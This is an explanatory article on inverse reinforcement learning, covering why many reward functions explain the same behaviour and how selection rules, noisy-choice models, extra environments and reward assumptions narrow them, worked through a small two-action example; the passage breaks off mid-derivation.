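# Identifiability and solution concepts in inverse reinforcement learning: what objectives can be recovered from observed behaviour

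## The problem: many objectives explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out an agent's objective from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL starts with observed behaviour and tries to recover the reward function. Researchers call the observed agent the expert, and it may be a driver, a helicopter pilot or a mouse in a maze.

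*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Russell suggested that it could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to write down directly. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms, two for a learner who knows the expert's whole policy and one for a learner who has only a finite set of trajectories. Economists had long studied a related problem called revealed preference, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes the connection explicit.

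Infinitely many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recall that Russell recognised this problem in 1998, observing that even perfect information about an expert's behaviour does not reveal which reward lies behind it. More data cannot solve this problem, so anyone developing a theory of IRL has to decide what would count as a solution before asking how to find one.

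### The environment and the expert

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP) without reward, which specifies every part of a decision problem except the objective. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon H (the number of stages at which the agent acts) and transition probabilities p_h(s' | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s' after action a in state s at stage h. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

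A small example shows most of what goes wrong. The agent starts in state s0 and the horizon is 2, so it acts twice before the episode ends. In s0, action L leads to state sL and action R leads to state sR, both with certainty. The expert plays L.

A policy π gives the probability π_h(a | s) of taking action a in state s at stage h. The expert's policy, π^E, plays L in s0 with probability 1. A reward function r assigns a number r_h(s, a) to each state, action and stage. Suppose the expert's true reward at stage 1 is −0.5 for L and 0.6 for R. At stage 2, it is 1 in sL and −0.5 in sR, whatever the action. The return is the sum of the rewards over both stages, so it is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 for L and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for R. The expert therefore maximises the return by playing L, even though R has the higher reward at stage 1.

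Larger problems need some bookkeeping to make such comparisons at every state. The value function V_h^π(s) is the return that an agent can expect from stage h onwards if it is in state s and follows policy π. The Q-function Q_h^π(s, a) is the same expectation for an agent that first takes action a and only then follows π. The two fit together through the Bellman equation,

Q_h^π(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_{s'} p_h(s' | s, a) V_{h+1}^π(s'),

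with V_{H+1} = 0 because nothing follows the last stage. One computes them backwards. In the example the second-stage values are V_2(sL) = 1 and V_2(sR) = −0.5. Stage 1 then gives Q_1(s0, L) = 0.5 and Q_1(s0, R) = 0.1, and since the expert plays L, V_1(s0) = 0.5.

The advantage, A_h^π(s, a) = Q_h^π(s, a) − V_h^π(s), measures how much better or worse an action is than following the policy from the same state. For the expert, L has advantage 0 and R has advantage −0.4. A policy is optimal if no action has a positive advantage in any state at any stage. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) use this definition in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and also keep every reward between −1 and 1. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prefer a weaker definition, which requires only that the policy have the highest expected return J from the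 starting states. Such a policy may take any action in states it never reaches. The two definitions agree in the example because second-stage actions do not affect the reward.

Many papers instead use an infinite horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The same ideas apply, with small changes to the formulas.

### Four sources of ambiguity

An IRL problem, in the formulation of Metelli and colleagues, is a pair: an MDP without reward and an expert's policy. To solve it, informally, is to find a reward that makes the policy optimal. To keep the arithmetic short, let every candidate reward in the example ignore the second action, as the true one does. A candidate is then four numbers, and it makes the expert optimal exactly when

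r_1(s0, L) + r_2(sL) ≥ r_1(s0, R) + r_2(sR).

That is one inequality for four unknowns. All of the following rewards satisfy it.

| Reward | L, stage 1 | R, stage 1 | In sL | In sR | Total for L | Total for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Constant (zero) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halved | −0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Shaped | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
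| Unchosen option changed | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 |

The constant reward is the simplest case. An agent that gets zero everywhere has no reason to prefer one option to another, so L is optimal for it, as is everything else. In practice people discard this reward as a nuisance, but it is hard to rule out on the evidence. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an indifferent agent may happen to behave just like an agent with a definite goal. A method guaranteed to recognise indifference whenever it was present would then wrongly report indifference for the goal-directed agent too. They therefore do not require an IRL algorithm to get this case right. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, still find a constant reward among the solutions of their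 constraints and need extra steps to keep an algorithm from returning it.

Positive scaling is a milder ambiguity. If L beats R by 0.4, halving every reward reduces the gap to 0.2 but leaves the ranking the same. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. A convention about units removes the ambiguity. Kim and colleagues, for instance, require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states and actions. Such a convention is harmless when the reward is used alone, but the units matter when it is added to another reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent whose unknown reward is added to a known, task-specific one. They show that two unknown rewards over states then produce the same optimal policies in every task only if they differ by a constant. Doubling the unknown reward changes its weight relative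 to the known one, which can change what the agent does.

Potential shaping is less obvious than either, and it matters most for what follows. Pick any function Φ_h(s) of state and stage, the potential, with Φ_{H+1} = 0 after the last stage. The shaped reward is

r'_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_{s'} p_h(s' | s, a) Φ_{h+1}(s') − Φ_h(s).

The reward for an action therefore increases by the expected potential of the next state and decreases by the potential of the current state. Over an episode, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so on average everything cancels except −Φ_1 at the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same cancellation applies from any later state s at step h, where the value and the Q-function both fall by Φ_h(s), so their difference,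 the advantage, does not change.

In the example, set Φ_1(s0) = 0, Φ_2(sL) = 1 and Φ_2(sR) = −0.5. At stage 1, L then earns −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 and R earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. At stage 2, the reward is 1 − 1 = 0 in sL and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 in sR. The totals are still 0.5 and 0.1, so the advantage of R is still −0.4. Under the true reward the expert accepts a loss now for a later gain, whereas under the shaped reward it takes the larger of two immediate rewards and nothing afterwards matters to it. We cannot distinguish these two motives by observing the expert in this environment.

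The idea comes from work on reward design, where engineers add extra rewards to help an algorithm learn and sometimes find that it learns the wrong thing. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which changes to the reward are safe. They found that positive linear transformations and added differences of potentials are safe, alone or combined, but any other change may produce suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. In discounted problems, the added term is γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is zero in terminal states (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). Adding the same constant to every reward over a fixed horizon is also potential shaping, with a potential equal to minus the constant times the number of stages left.

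The last source of ambiguity is the options that the expert rejects. The choice of L shows that R is no better, but not how much worse it is. R totals −2 in the last row of the table, which is far worse than L, and 0.1 under the true reward, which is only slightly worse. If a third action M were available, the choice of L would also leave open whether R or M comes second. This is consistent with the result of Ng and colleagues, which concerns changes to the reward that preserve optimal behaviour in every environment. The penalty on R preserves it because of where R happens to lead in this one. For the same reason, Amin and Singh treat this kind of ambiguity as the serious one. They regard constant rewards and changes of units as matters of representation, which no experiment can settle and which hardly matter, whereas an experimenter who watches the same agent in other environments can rule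 out rewards that fit its behaviour in the first.

The four sources overlap, and Metelli and colleagues use a result that describes the overlap exactly. Every reward that makes the expert optimal is the sum of a shaping term and a penalty, possibly zero, on actions the expert never plays. For a constant reward, all the penalties are zero, and rescaling multiplies both parts. In the example, the expert's choice of L requires only that the advantage of R not be positive. That advantage is −0.4 under the true and the shaped reward, −0.2 under the halved one, −2.5 under the changed one and 0 under the constant one.

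### What behaviour determines and what data can supply

So far the learner has known the expert's policy and the environment exactly. Questions about what it can recover under that assumption are questions of identifiability, which Skalse and colleagues put in a general form. They treat the data source as a function f that maps each reward to the behaviour it produces. If f(r) = f(r'), no amount of data from that source can distinguish r from r', so the reward is identifiable only up to changes that leave f(r) unchanged. Which changes these are depends on the behaviour model, the assumed rule by which a reward produces behaviour. Some models assume the expert is exactly optimal, while others let the expert choose with some noise, so that the frequency of its mistakes carries information about how much reward each mistake loses. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) observe in *Reward Compatibility*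 that researchers who apply different behaviour models to the same policy are in effect trying to estimate different rewards.

Real learners have only samples. An object is learnable if a learner can estimate it to any desired accuracy given enough data of the kind available, and this may be impossible even when the object is identifiable. Which objects are learnable depends heavily on how the learner gets its data, and the literature covers three kinds of access.

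With a generative model, the learner can choose any state, action and stage and receive a sample of the next state. It can also choose any state and stage and receive a sample of the expert's action there. In the example, it could query where R leads, or what the expert would do in sR, a state the expert never visits. Metelli and colleagues work in this setting. A forward model is more restrictive because the learner has to start where the environment starts and follow a policy to the end. It can still learn about sR, but only by taking R and going there. With a fixed dataset, the learner has only recorded trajectories of the expert, sometimes with a second batch from another policy that explored more widely, and cannot collect more.

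Lazzati and colleagues argue in *Offline Inverse RL* that learning from a fixed dataset is by far the most common case in practice, and that it is unrealistic in most applications to assume the learner can query the expert anywhere. Their later paper adds a safety reason: an algorithm that explores for itself may damage a helicopter or hurt people in traffic.

The usefulness of a fixed dataset depends on its coverage, meaning which states and actions appear in it with positive probability. Suppose the data in the example are the expert's own trajectories. The expert always takes L from s0 to sL, so no number of trajectories will show where R leads. If R leads to sR, the true reward makes the expert optimal. If R led to sL instead, both actions would end in the same state, and L would be better only if its immediate reward were higher. The true reward gives −0.5 for L and 0.6 for R, so it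 would not make the expert optimal. The learner cannot tell these two environments apart, so it cannot determine whether the true reward is compatible with the expert's behaviour. The policy and the environment define the set of compatible rewards, but the learner cannot recover that set from these data.

Because many objectives can explain the same behaviour, the choice of what an IRL method should return needs separate consideration. A solution concept defines that object. "The expert's reward" is a poor solution concept under exact optimality, since even perfect knowledge of the policy does not determine it. "All rewards compatible with the expert" avoids this problem, but a fixed dataset may not be enough to estimate that set. A good solution concept must be determined by behaviour and possible to estimate from the available data, and it should be useful to whoever wanted the reward.

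Researchers have proposed several kinds of output for a method. The first is a single reward, chosen from the compatible ones by a rule such as the widest margin over rival policies or the greatest entropy. The second is an equivalence class of rewards that differ only in harmless ways. Narrowing the rewards to such a class takes further information; Cao and colleagues, for instance, use behaviour under a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment. The third is the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal and leaves the choice among them for later. When the data cover too little to determine this set, a method can instead return bounds on it. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues use the largest learnable set inside it and the smallest learnable set around it. *Reward Compatibility* instead gives every candidate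 reward a score, based on how much less return the expert's policy earns under that reward than the best policy would.

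## Choosing one reward by a rule

Most people who want a reward function want exactly one. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains on a single reward, and a biologist who explains an animal's behaviour by its goals has to say what those goals are. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) describes the same need in mobile robotics. A robot's perception system detects features such as slope and vegetation, and its planner searches a map of costs (negative rewards) for the path with the lowest total cost. Engineers usually set the costs by hand and check them by watching the robot, although it would be far easier to show it a good path. The planner needs one cost map, so a method that learns the costs from that path has to choose one.

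The oldest answer in IRL is to let a stated criterion choose, usually the widest margin or the greatest entropy.

### The widest margin

Ng and Russell's criterion, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, favours rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best action by as much as possible. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, writes the margin in state s with Q-functions. For an expert who always takes action π^E(s) in state s, it is

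Q^E(s, π^E(s)) − max_{a ≠ π^E(s)} Q^E(s, a),

where Q^E is the Q-function of the expert's policy. The method adds up the margins over all states and subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, where λ is a number the user chooses. It then maximises the result over all rewards that stay within a fixed bound and leave no margin negative. Once the policy is fixed, every Q-value is a linear function of the rewards, so this is a linear programme and standard software can solve it. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most places. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the programme and remark that Ng and Russell chose these criteria to get a unique solution.

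In the example with actions L and R, only the choice in s0 matters, so there is one margin:

[r_1(s0, L) + r_2(sL)] − [r_1(s0, R) + r_2(sR)].

When λ is 0 and every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the rule selects 1 for L and in sL, and −1 for R and in sR. These values give the widest margin because the four rewards can vary independently. The resulting gap is 2 − (−2) = 4, while the true gap is 0.4.

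The tenfold exaggeration could be mistaken for a choice of units, but the signs are also wrong. The true reward favours R at stage 1, while the selected reward makes L better both immediately and later. Anyone who used the selected reward to explain the expert's behaviour would miss that the expert accepts an immediate loss for a later gain.

The penalty does not solve this problem. Suppose it is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the four numbers. Moving any of them one unit away from zero in the direction that favours L adds 1 to the gap and λ to the penalty. The selected reward is therefore the same as before for any λ below 1, and zero everywhere for any λ above 1. The expert's behaviour gives no reason to choose one λ over another.

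Maximum-margin planning compares whole policies instead of single actions. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w, and f(π) stands for the feature totals that policy π is expected to collect. A loss function L(π) measures how far π departs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the states that the planner visits and the teacher did not. For a single demonstration, with simplified constants, the problem is to

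minimise ½‖w‖² + Cζ, subject to w · f(π^E) + ζ ≥ max_π [w · f(π) + L(π)].

The expert's return must exceed that of every other policy by a margin that grows with that policy's loss, so behaviour very different from the expert's must score much lower than behaviour close to it. The slack variable ζ ≥ 0 allows for imperfect demonstrations by permitting violations, with a penalty weighted by C. Ratliff and colleagues fix the margin and look for small weights, because doubling w would double every difference in return. Ng and Russell instead cap the rewards and maximise the margin.

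We can apply this to the example by giving each of the four numbers its own feature and allowing no slack. An agent that plays R visits one state that the expert does not, so its loss is 1 and the gap must be at least 1. The smallest weights that achieve this are 0.25 for L, −0.25 for R, 0.25 in sL and −0.25 in sR. These are the linear programme's values divided by four, so they have the same wrong signs.

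Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on maps of outdoor terrain. In one region, they demonstrated two styles of travel, one that kept to the road and another that was more clandestine. In a second region, not used in training, the planner produced paths in whichever style it had learned. They judged this result by looking at the maps, but it makes a good practical case for choosing a single reward. The planner can use a cost for each feature to find paths on a new map, whereas a demonstrated path is useful only on its own map.

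### When imitation can ignore the ambiguity

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that some users do not need the right reward at all. Their running case is highway driving, where a driver weighs safe distances, lane changes and much else without being able to state the weights. They assume that the true reward is w* · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k known features of state s, each between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the unknown weights w* sum to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals it can expect to collect,

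μ(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)],

so its return is J(π) = w* · μ(π). Now take any policy π whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's. Then

|J(π) − J(π^E)| = |w* · (μ(π) − μ(π^E))|
≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(π^E)‖ ≤ ε.

The first line uses only the linearity of the reward. The second uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that w* has length at most 1. The bound holds for every permitted w*, so a learner who matches the expert's features also matches the expert's return without identifying the expert's weights.

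Abbeel and Ng's algorithm still guesses a reward in each round. It finds the reward weights under which the expert most outperforms all the policies found so far, computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights give the expert an advantage of more than ε over every policy on the list. Some mixture of the listed policies then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. To follow a mixture, the agent draws one policy at random at the start and keeps to it. Abbeel and Ng state that the guessed weights need not be the expert's.

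The number of demonstrations this takes depends on the number of features, not states. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with k features, 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) trajectories are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10 features, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 12,000 trajectories to match the expert to within a tenth of the largest possible return. One of their test problems had 16,384 grid cells but only 64 features.

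The guarantee holds in full only if the features cover everything the expert cares about. If they miss part of the true reward, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest value of that part. For example, features for speed and lane will not capture a driver's habit of avoiding streets near schools. The inequality also limits how far the policy can outperform the expert, so a policy that matches an imperfect expert's features inherits the expert's shortfall. And both sets of feature expectations come from the same environment, so the guarantee does not extend to a different one. Within those limits, someone who only wants a machine to perform as well as the expert can ignore the ambiguity of the reward.

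### The greatest entropy

Matching features leaves an ambiguity of its own, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out. Many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can have the same feature expectations. Their rule is to choose the probability distribution over paths that matches the expert's features and otherwise has the greatest entropy, meaning that it shows no preference between paths beyond what the match requires. In an environment without randomness, that distribution is

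P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where ζ is now a path, f_ζ is its total of each feature, θ holds the reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

The learner chooses θ to maximise the likelihood of the observed paths. The slope of the average log-likelihood is

f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ,

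the expert's average feature totals minus the model's. At the maximum the slope is zero, so the two agree and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues fall back on an approximation which assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

They present the method as a remedy for imperfect demonstrations, where margin rules work poorly because no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They tested it on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 75.3% for maximum-margin planning and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. These figures measure how well each model predicts routes, but they cannot establish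 whether the learned costs match the drivers' own, which are unknown.

In the example, maximizing entropy determines a distribution over paths but not the reward. Suppose that 60 of 100 recorded trajectories take L. If g is the gap between the totals for L and R, the model gives L probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and the likelihood is greatest when g = ln(60/40), or about 0.405. This is close to the true gap of 0.4, but the likelihood depends on the rewards only through g. The shaped reward from the earlier table has the same gap as the true reward, so the two fit equally well.

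In practice, the optimiser and its starting point determine which reward the method returns. Plain gradient ascent that starts from zero moves all four numbers by equal amounts and stops near 0.1 for L, −0.1 for R, 0.1 in sL and −0.1 in sR. If it started from the true reward, it would hardly move. If the expert took L every time, the likelihood would keep rising with the gap, so with rewards between −1 and 1 the method would return the same reward as the linear programme. Some researchers treat the exponential formula as a theory of how experts really choose, which lets them draw stronger conclusions from the frequencies.

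### The criterion as an assumption

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, object that a selection rule changes the problem to finding the reward that both explains the behaviour and satisfies the rule, and that the result may cause trouble in applications. They apply this objection to both the margin rules and the maximum-entropy method, where the optimisation algorithm determines which reward is chosen.

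A small change to the rule can change how rewards are ranked. Komanduru and Honorio propose minimising the sum of the absolute rewards while keeping every margin at 1 or more, partly because this favours simple rewards. In the example, a reward of 1 in sL and 0 everywhere else meets that requirement with a sum of 1. So does the reward selected by maximum-margin planning, which has four entries of absolute value 0.25. The two rewards tie under the new rule, but the second has a smaller sum of squares. The first describes an agent that wants only to reach sL, while the second describes one that also likes taking L for its own sake.

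Defenders of selection can reply that any conclusion from incomplete evidence needs an assumption, and that here the assumption is written down, so others can dispute it. Ratliff and colleagues show how a user might put domain knowledge into the rule. An engineer can require one kind of terrain to have at least twice the cost of another, start from a prior guess at the weights, or use the loss function to mark certain actions as poor choices. People who know the terrain can dispute each of these decisions.

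Komanduru and Honorio's work also supports asking for a margin when the learner has only estimated the transition probabilities. If some reward gives the expert a clear margin in the true environment, and the estimation errors are small enough relative to that margin, the reward their method selects makes the expert's policy optimal in the true environment too. This is a good reason to want a margin when the aim is to reproduce behaviour, but it doesn't show that the expert's own preference was strong. The argument is therefore more useful to an engineer who can test a robot than to a scientist who wants to know an animal's goal.

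### From an accurate set to a selected reward

A learner with finite data applies its rule to an estimate of the set of compatible rewards. Metelli and colleagues prove guarantees for the estimated set as a whole. In 2023, they listed as an open question how these guarantees relate to guarantees for one reward selected by a specific criterion.

Metelli and colleagues measure accuracy by the distance between sets of rewards. Two sets are within ε of each other if every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most ε at any state, action and stage. If the estimated set is within ε of the set of rewards compatible with the expert, a reward picked from it by any rule is within ε of a compatible one. They also show that each reward in the estimated set has a compatible counterpart under which a policy trained on the estimated reward loses at most a constant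 times Hε in performance.

This does not place the selected reward near the one that the same rule would have picked with perfect knowledge. To see why, change the example so that R leads to sL or sR with equal probability, and L leads to sL with probability 0.5 + η and otherwise to sR. The gap is now

r_1(s0, L) − r_1(s0, R) + η [r_2(sL) − r_2(sR)].

If η is 0.01, the widest margin requires a reward of 1 in sL and −1 in sR. If the learner estimates η as −0.01, these two rewards swap. An error of 0.02 in one probability barely moves the boundary of the compatible set, yet it moves the selected rewards in sL and sR from one end of their range to the other. Both selected reward functions still make L optimal in the true environment, because the first-stage rewards of 1 and −1 outweigh the rest. The error therefore does no harm if the goal is to imitate the expert, but it reverses the conclusion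 about which state the expert prefers.

Metelli and colleagues found a similar jump when they required every reward in the compatible set to give the expert a fixed minimum margin. With this requirement, a small error in the transition probabilities can leave no reward that qualifies, whereas without it the same error changes the set only slightly.

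## Adding information until the reward is determined

A selection rule picks one reward without adding information about the expert. Many researchers would rather observe more, or assume more about how the expert behaves, until only one reward fits. Cao and colleagues justify this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when governments change their policies, so a model that merely fits past decisions can fail under a new policy. Similarly, a reward that reproduces behaviour in one environment may predict the wrong behaviour in another.

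### What occasional mistakes reveal

Entropy-regularised choice is a behaviour model in which the expert sometimes takes a worse action, but makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The expert maximises the expected value of

Σ_t γ^t [r(s_t, a_t) + λ H(π(· | s_t))],

where H(π(· | s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of its choice in state s. The number λ > 0 sets how much randomness is worth to the expert, and has nothing to do with the penalty weight in Ng and Russell's programme. The best policy follows from three equations:

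Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) V(s'),

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ).

The expert almost always takes the best action when λ is close to zero, and chooses almost evenly among the actions when λ is large. For any two actions in the same state, λ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values, so an observer who knows λ can calculate that difference from how often the expert takes each action.

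Suppose λ = 0.4 in the example with actions L and R. The entropy bonus at the second stage is the same in sL and sR, so it cancels, and the gap between L and R is still 0.4. The expert therefore takes L with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.4/0.4)), or about 73%. This removes three of the four ambiguities from the earlier table, because the constant reward would give 50%, the halved reward 62%, and the reward that heavily penalises R would give more than 99%. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) points out that people often cite the constant reward as proof that the problem is hopeless, but that under this behaviour model a constant reward cannot explain most policies.

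Only the shaped reward, whose gap is also 0.4, survives.

### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues describe exactly what remains open. Take a policy π that gives every action a positive probability in every state, and choose any function v of the state. There is then exactly one reward for which π is the optimal policy and v is its value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) v(s').

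One half of the proof only rearranges the equations above. Taking logarithms of the third equation gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q with its definition and solving for r gives the formula, with V in place of v. Every reward that explains the policy therefore has this form.

The other half shows that every choice of v works. Define r by the formula and try v as the value function. Then Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s), and the second equation gives

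λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a | s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equations for a value function. Those equations have only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the value function and π is the optimal policy.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The k action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining n unknowns are the values v(s), one for each state. Changing them is potential shaping with the sign of the potential reversed.

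In the two-stage example, the formula holds with γ = 1 and a separate v for each stage. If v is zero everywhere, the reward at stage 1 is about −0.13 for L and −0.53 for R, and every second-stage action gets −0.28. This reward describes an expert who cares only about the present choice. If v is about 0.90 in s0, 1.28 in sL and −0.22 in sR, the formula gives the true reward. Both rewards fit the frequencies perfectly. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods in effect hold v constant and so treat the expert as short-sighted.

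The result is stronger than the one Ng and colleagues proved for reward design, which concerns changes that are safe in every environment. With entropy regularisation, shaping is the only reward change that preserves the policy, even in a single environment. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) use the theorem in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* to tell engineers which bonuses they can add to a reward to speed up learning.

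Cao and colleagues also tried the inverse problem numerically, in a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave an optimiser the exact transition probabilities and the exact policy of an agent with discount factor 0.95, and ran it from six random starting points. It reproduced the policy with errors on the order of 0.0001, but the rewards it returned did not match the true one. Since these inputs were exact, sampling error cannot explain the mismatch.

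### A second environment or discount factor

An observer can infer the total value of an action from the policy, but not how that value is split between immediate and future rewards. To separate the two, the observer can change the future part while keeping the immediate rewards fixed.

In a second version of the example, R also leads to sL, so both actions end in the same state. Only the immediate rewards now distinguish them, and the gap is −0.5 − 0.6 = −1.1. The expert takes L with probability 1/(1 + e^(1.1/0.4)), or about 6%. An observer who sees the expert take L 73% of the time in the first environment and 6% in the second calculates gaps of 0.4 and −1.1. The second gap is the difference between the immediate rewards, and the first exceeds it by 1.5, which must be the difference between the rewards in sL and sR. Under the shaped reward, the expert would have taken L 73% of the time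 in both environments, so the second observation rules it out. The observer still can't determine one constant at each stage, but these constants can never affect a choice.

A change in patience also determines the later difference. If an expert with the same rewards gives the second stage half weight, the gap is −1.1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.35. This is 0.75 below the gap of 0.4 at full weight, so half the later difference is 0.75 and the whole difference is again 1.5.

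Cao and colleagues prove the general version for two agents who have the same reward and differ in discount factor, environment or both. Write a tilde over everything that belongs to the second agent. The formula from the last section must give the same reward for both, so

λ log [π(a | s)/π̃(a | s)] = γ Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) v(s') − γ̃ Σ_{s'} p̃(s' | s, a) ṽ(s') − v(s) + ṽ(s)

for every state and action. The left side is known. The right side is linear in the unknown values v and ṽ, so this is a system of nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Adding suitable constants to v and ṽ never disturbs the equations. If nothing else leaves them undisturbed, v is determined up to a constant, and so is the reward. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of problems value-distinguishing. Formally, the equation

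w(s) − γ Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_{s'} p̃(s' | s, a) w̃(s') for all s and a

must force w or w̃ to be constant. In the language of linear algebra, the system must have rank 2n − 1. An observer can check this before collecting any behaviour, because it depends only on the environments and the discount factors.

A second environment can have different dynamics from the first and still add no information about the reward. Suppose that in one version of the example L always leads to sL, while R leads there half the time. In another, L leads to sL half the time and R always leads to sR. In both, choosing L instead of R raises the probability of reaching sL by 0.5, so the gap is −0.35 both times.

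With two discount factors in one environment, recovery fails if the agent's actions never change the expected value of some non-constant function of the next state. For example, suppose mornings and evenings alternate whatever the agent does. Adding a bonus to every morning's reward changes none of its decisions at any discount factor, so no pair of discount factors can reveal the bonus. By contrast, Cao and colleagues find two discount factors sufficient for a one-dimensional system with a quadratic reward, where each action shifts the next state. Their example traces back to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 question of whether an engineer could recover a quadratic cost from the controller that minimises it.

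In the random environment with 10 states, adding the policy of a second agent with discount factor 0.25 let the optimiser recover the reward up to a constant from all six starting points, with errors about a tenth as large as before. This is good confirmation of the theorem, but the conditions were generous. Both policies were exact, and the two agents discounted future rewards very differently. A reward two steps ahead keeps 90% of its weight for the first agent and about 6% for the second.

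When the two environments are more alike, errors in the data affect the solution more. Cao and colleagues warn that with estimated policies the linear system must be well conditioned, so that small errors in the data don't cause large errors in the solution. Suppose R leads to sL with probability only 0.1 in the second environment. The expert then takes L about 70% of the time, against 73% in the first, and the observer has to multiply the small difference between the two gaps by ten to get 1.5. An error of one percentage point in each frequency can move the answer by almost 1. When R always leads to sL, the same errors move it by less than 0.1.

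Amin and Singh's work shows how much of this depends on the expert's mistakes. They assume that the expert is exactly optimal and that the reward depends only on the state, and they let the experimenter choose the environments. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, suitably chosen environments then determine the reward up to a constant and a change of scale. In the L/R example, suppose the experimenter can set the probability q that R leads to sL. An exactly optimal expert plays L when q is below about 0.27 and R when it is above. Each environment therefore shows only whether its q is above or below the switching point. By halving the interval each time, the experimenter can locate that point to within 0.001 using ten environments. This reveals that R's immediate advantage is 73% of the difference between sL and sR, but not how large either quantity is. If the expert's choices are noisy,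 two environments are enough, and λ sets the scale.

### Assumptions about the reward

An observer with only one environment can still remove the ambiguity by assuming something about the reward itself. Economists have done this for decades in dynamic discrete choice models, where each action's payoff includes a private shock that the agent sees and the observer doesn't, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks are independent, average zero and follow a Gumbel distribution of unit scale, the agent's choice probabilities are those of entropy-regularised choice with λ = 1. No amount of data on states and actions can therefore distinguish an agent who chooses perfectly given hidden shocks from one who chooses partly at random.

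Kang credits two economists, Magnac and Thesmar, with proving in 2002 that payoffs in this model are determined only up to shaping. Their remedy was to fix the payoff of one action in every state, the anchor action, usually at zero. Call the anchor a_s. Its zero reward turns the equations for Q, V and π into

V(s) = γ Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a_s) V(s') − λ log π(a_s | s).

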